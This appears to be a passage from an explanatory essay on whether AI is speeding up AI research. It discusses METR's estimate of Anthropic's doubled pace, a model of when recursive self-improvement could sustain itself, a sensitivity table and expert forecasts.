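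If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI therefore makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is fairly close to what Anthropic said in August. METR's headline sounds more dramatic because the two were measuring different things.

The estimate depends heavily on how the data are analysed. Other reasonable methods gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR itself raised. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic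 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and rapid progress attracts investors. But its chief executive had also just called for the industry to slow down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions also protect the claims from criticism.

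Staff surveys gave a much larger figure than the index. Users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey at the company in May, partly because it was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Research may also speed up much less than coding does, because researchers may still spend most of the week waiting for training runs.

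### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The pace of AI research could double without Good's explosion having begun. A company that gives its researchers better tools may work twice as fast and then stay at that speed, as long as it keeps adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if staff and computing power stopped growing, which requires r × b to be greater than 1.

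They estimate r from two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes r about 1. The loop then sustains itself only if a doubling in efficiency at least doubles research effort. By their estimate, a doubling in efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index, so each point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

To test this, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the effect of AI on engineers' work was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well short of 15. At that rate, a doubling in efficiency raises research effort by just under half. With staff and chips fixed, each doubling would take about 1.35 times as long as the last, as in the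 third row of the first table.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and it is very sensitive to the value of r. They list estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold. The table applies their method to these estimates, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
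|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, 9 per cent is already enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain. If the true gain was twofold, the figure is only about 4 per cent per point, and the loop falls short in every row of the table.

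The value of b is probably rising, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. Anthropic's newer survey would imply a large rise. If research effort really doubled between Mythos 5 and the latest internal model, the loop would pass the 15 per cent mark unless the new model scored at least five points higher. But the survey is the same weak kind of evidence, and it measures people's own work rather than the whole company's research. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

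Even a self-sustaining loop might change little at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI could become extremely good at programming, mathematics and its own training, where a computer can check the answers, and improve much more slowly at running a hospital. Advances in the narrow abilities might carry over to the broad ones, for instance if AI systems found a way to learn from far fewer examples.

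Progress in 2026 was faster than some careful forecasters had expected. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. The Epoch index is roughly linear in the logarithm of effective compute, so METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic would be much of that threefold increase, if it is correct and other companies follow.

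Forecasts for the next step are bolder. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. More than 20 researchers wrote in a paper, which Exame reported on in September, that by some tentative extrapolations AI would automate research projects of several months by the middle of 2028. All these forecasts assume that trends measured on short, well-defined tasks will also hold for long, vague ones, on which the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly.

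### Narayanan's exception

In July 2026, Narayanan said that the normal-technology framework does not cover discontinuities such as recursive self-improvement. He takes the possibility seriously but says he is not very worried about it, because nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

If the framework has an exception for self-improvement, the history of electricity can't show that AI is normal, because it can't show that the exception will never apply. Whether it applies depends on facts about AI research, such as the values of r and b. Narayanan does not concede that self-improvement would change society overnight, with good reason, since most organisations outside the laboratories would still adapt slowly.

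The word "discontinuity" also makes the exception hard to apply. He and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, and so does the AI Futures Project. If Anthropic's pace doubled again each year, progress would be 32 times as fast after five years, yet there might never be a day when anyone could say the discontinuity had arrived. The exception would be easier to test if it were defined by a rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues have published a list of figures that would help, including the computing used to train recent models and how laboratories divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI systems.
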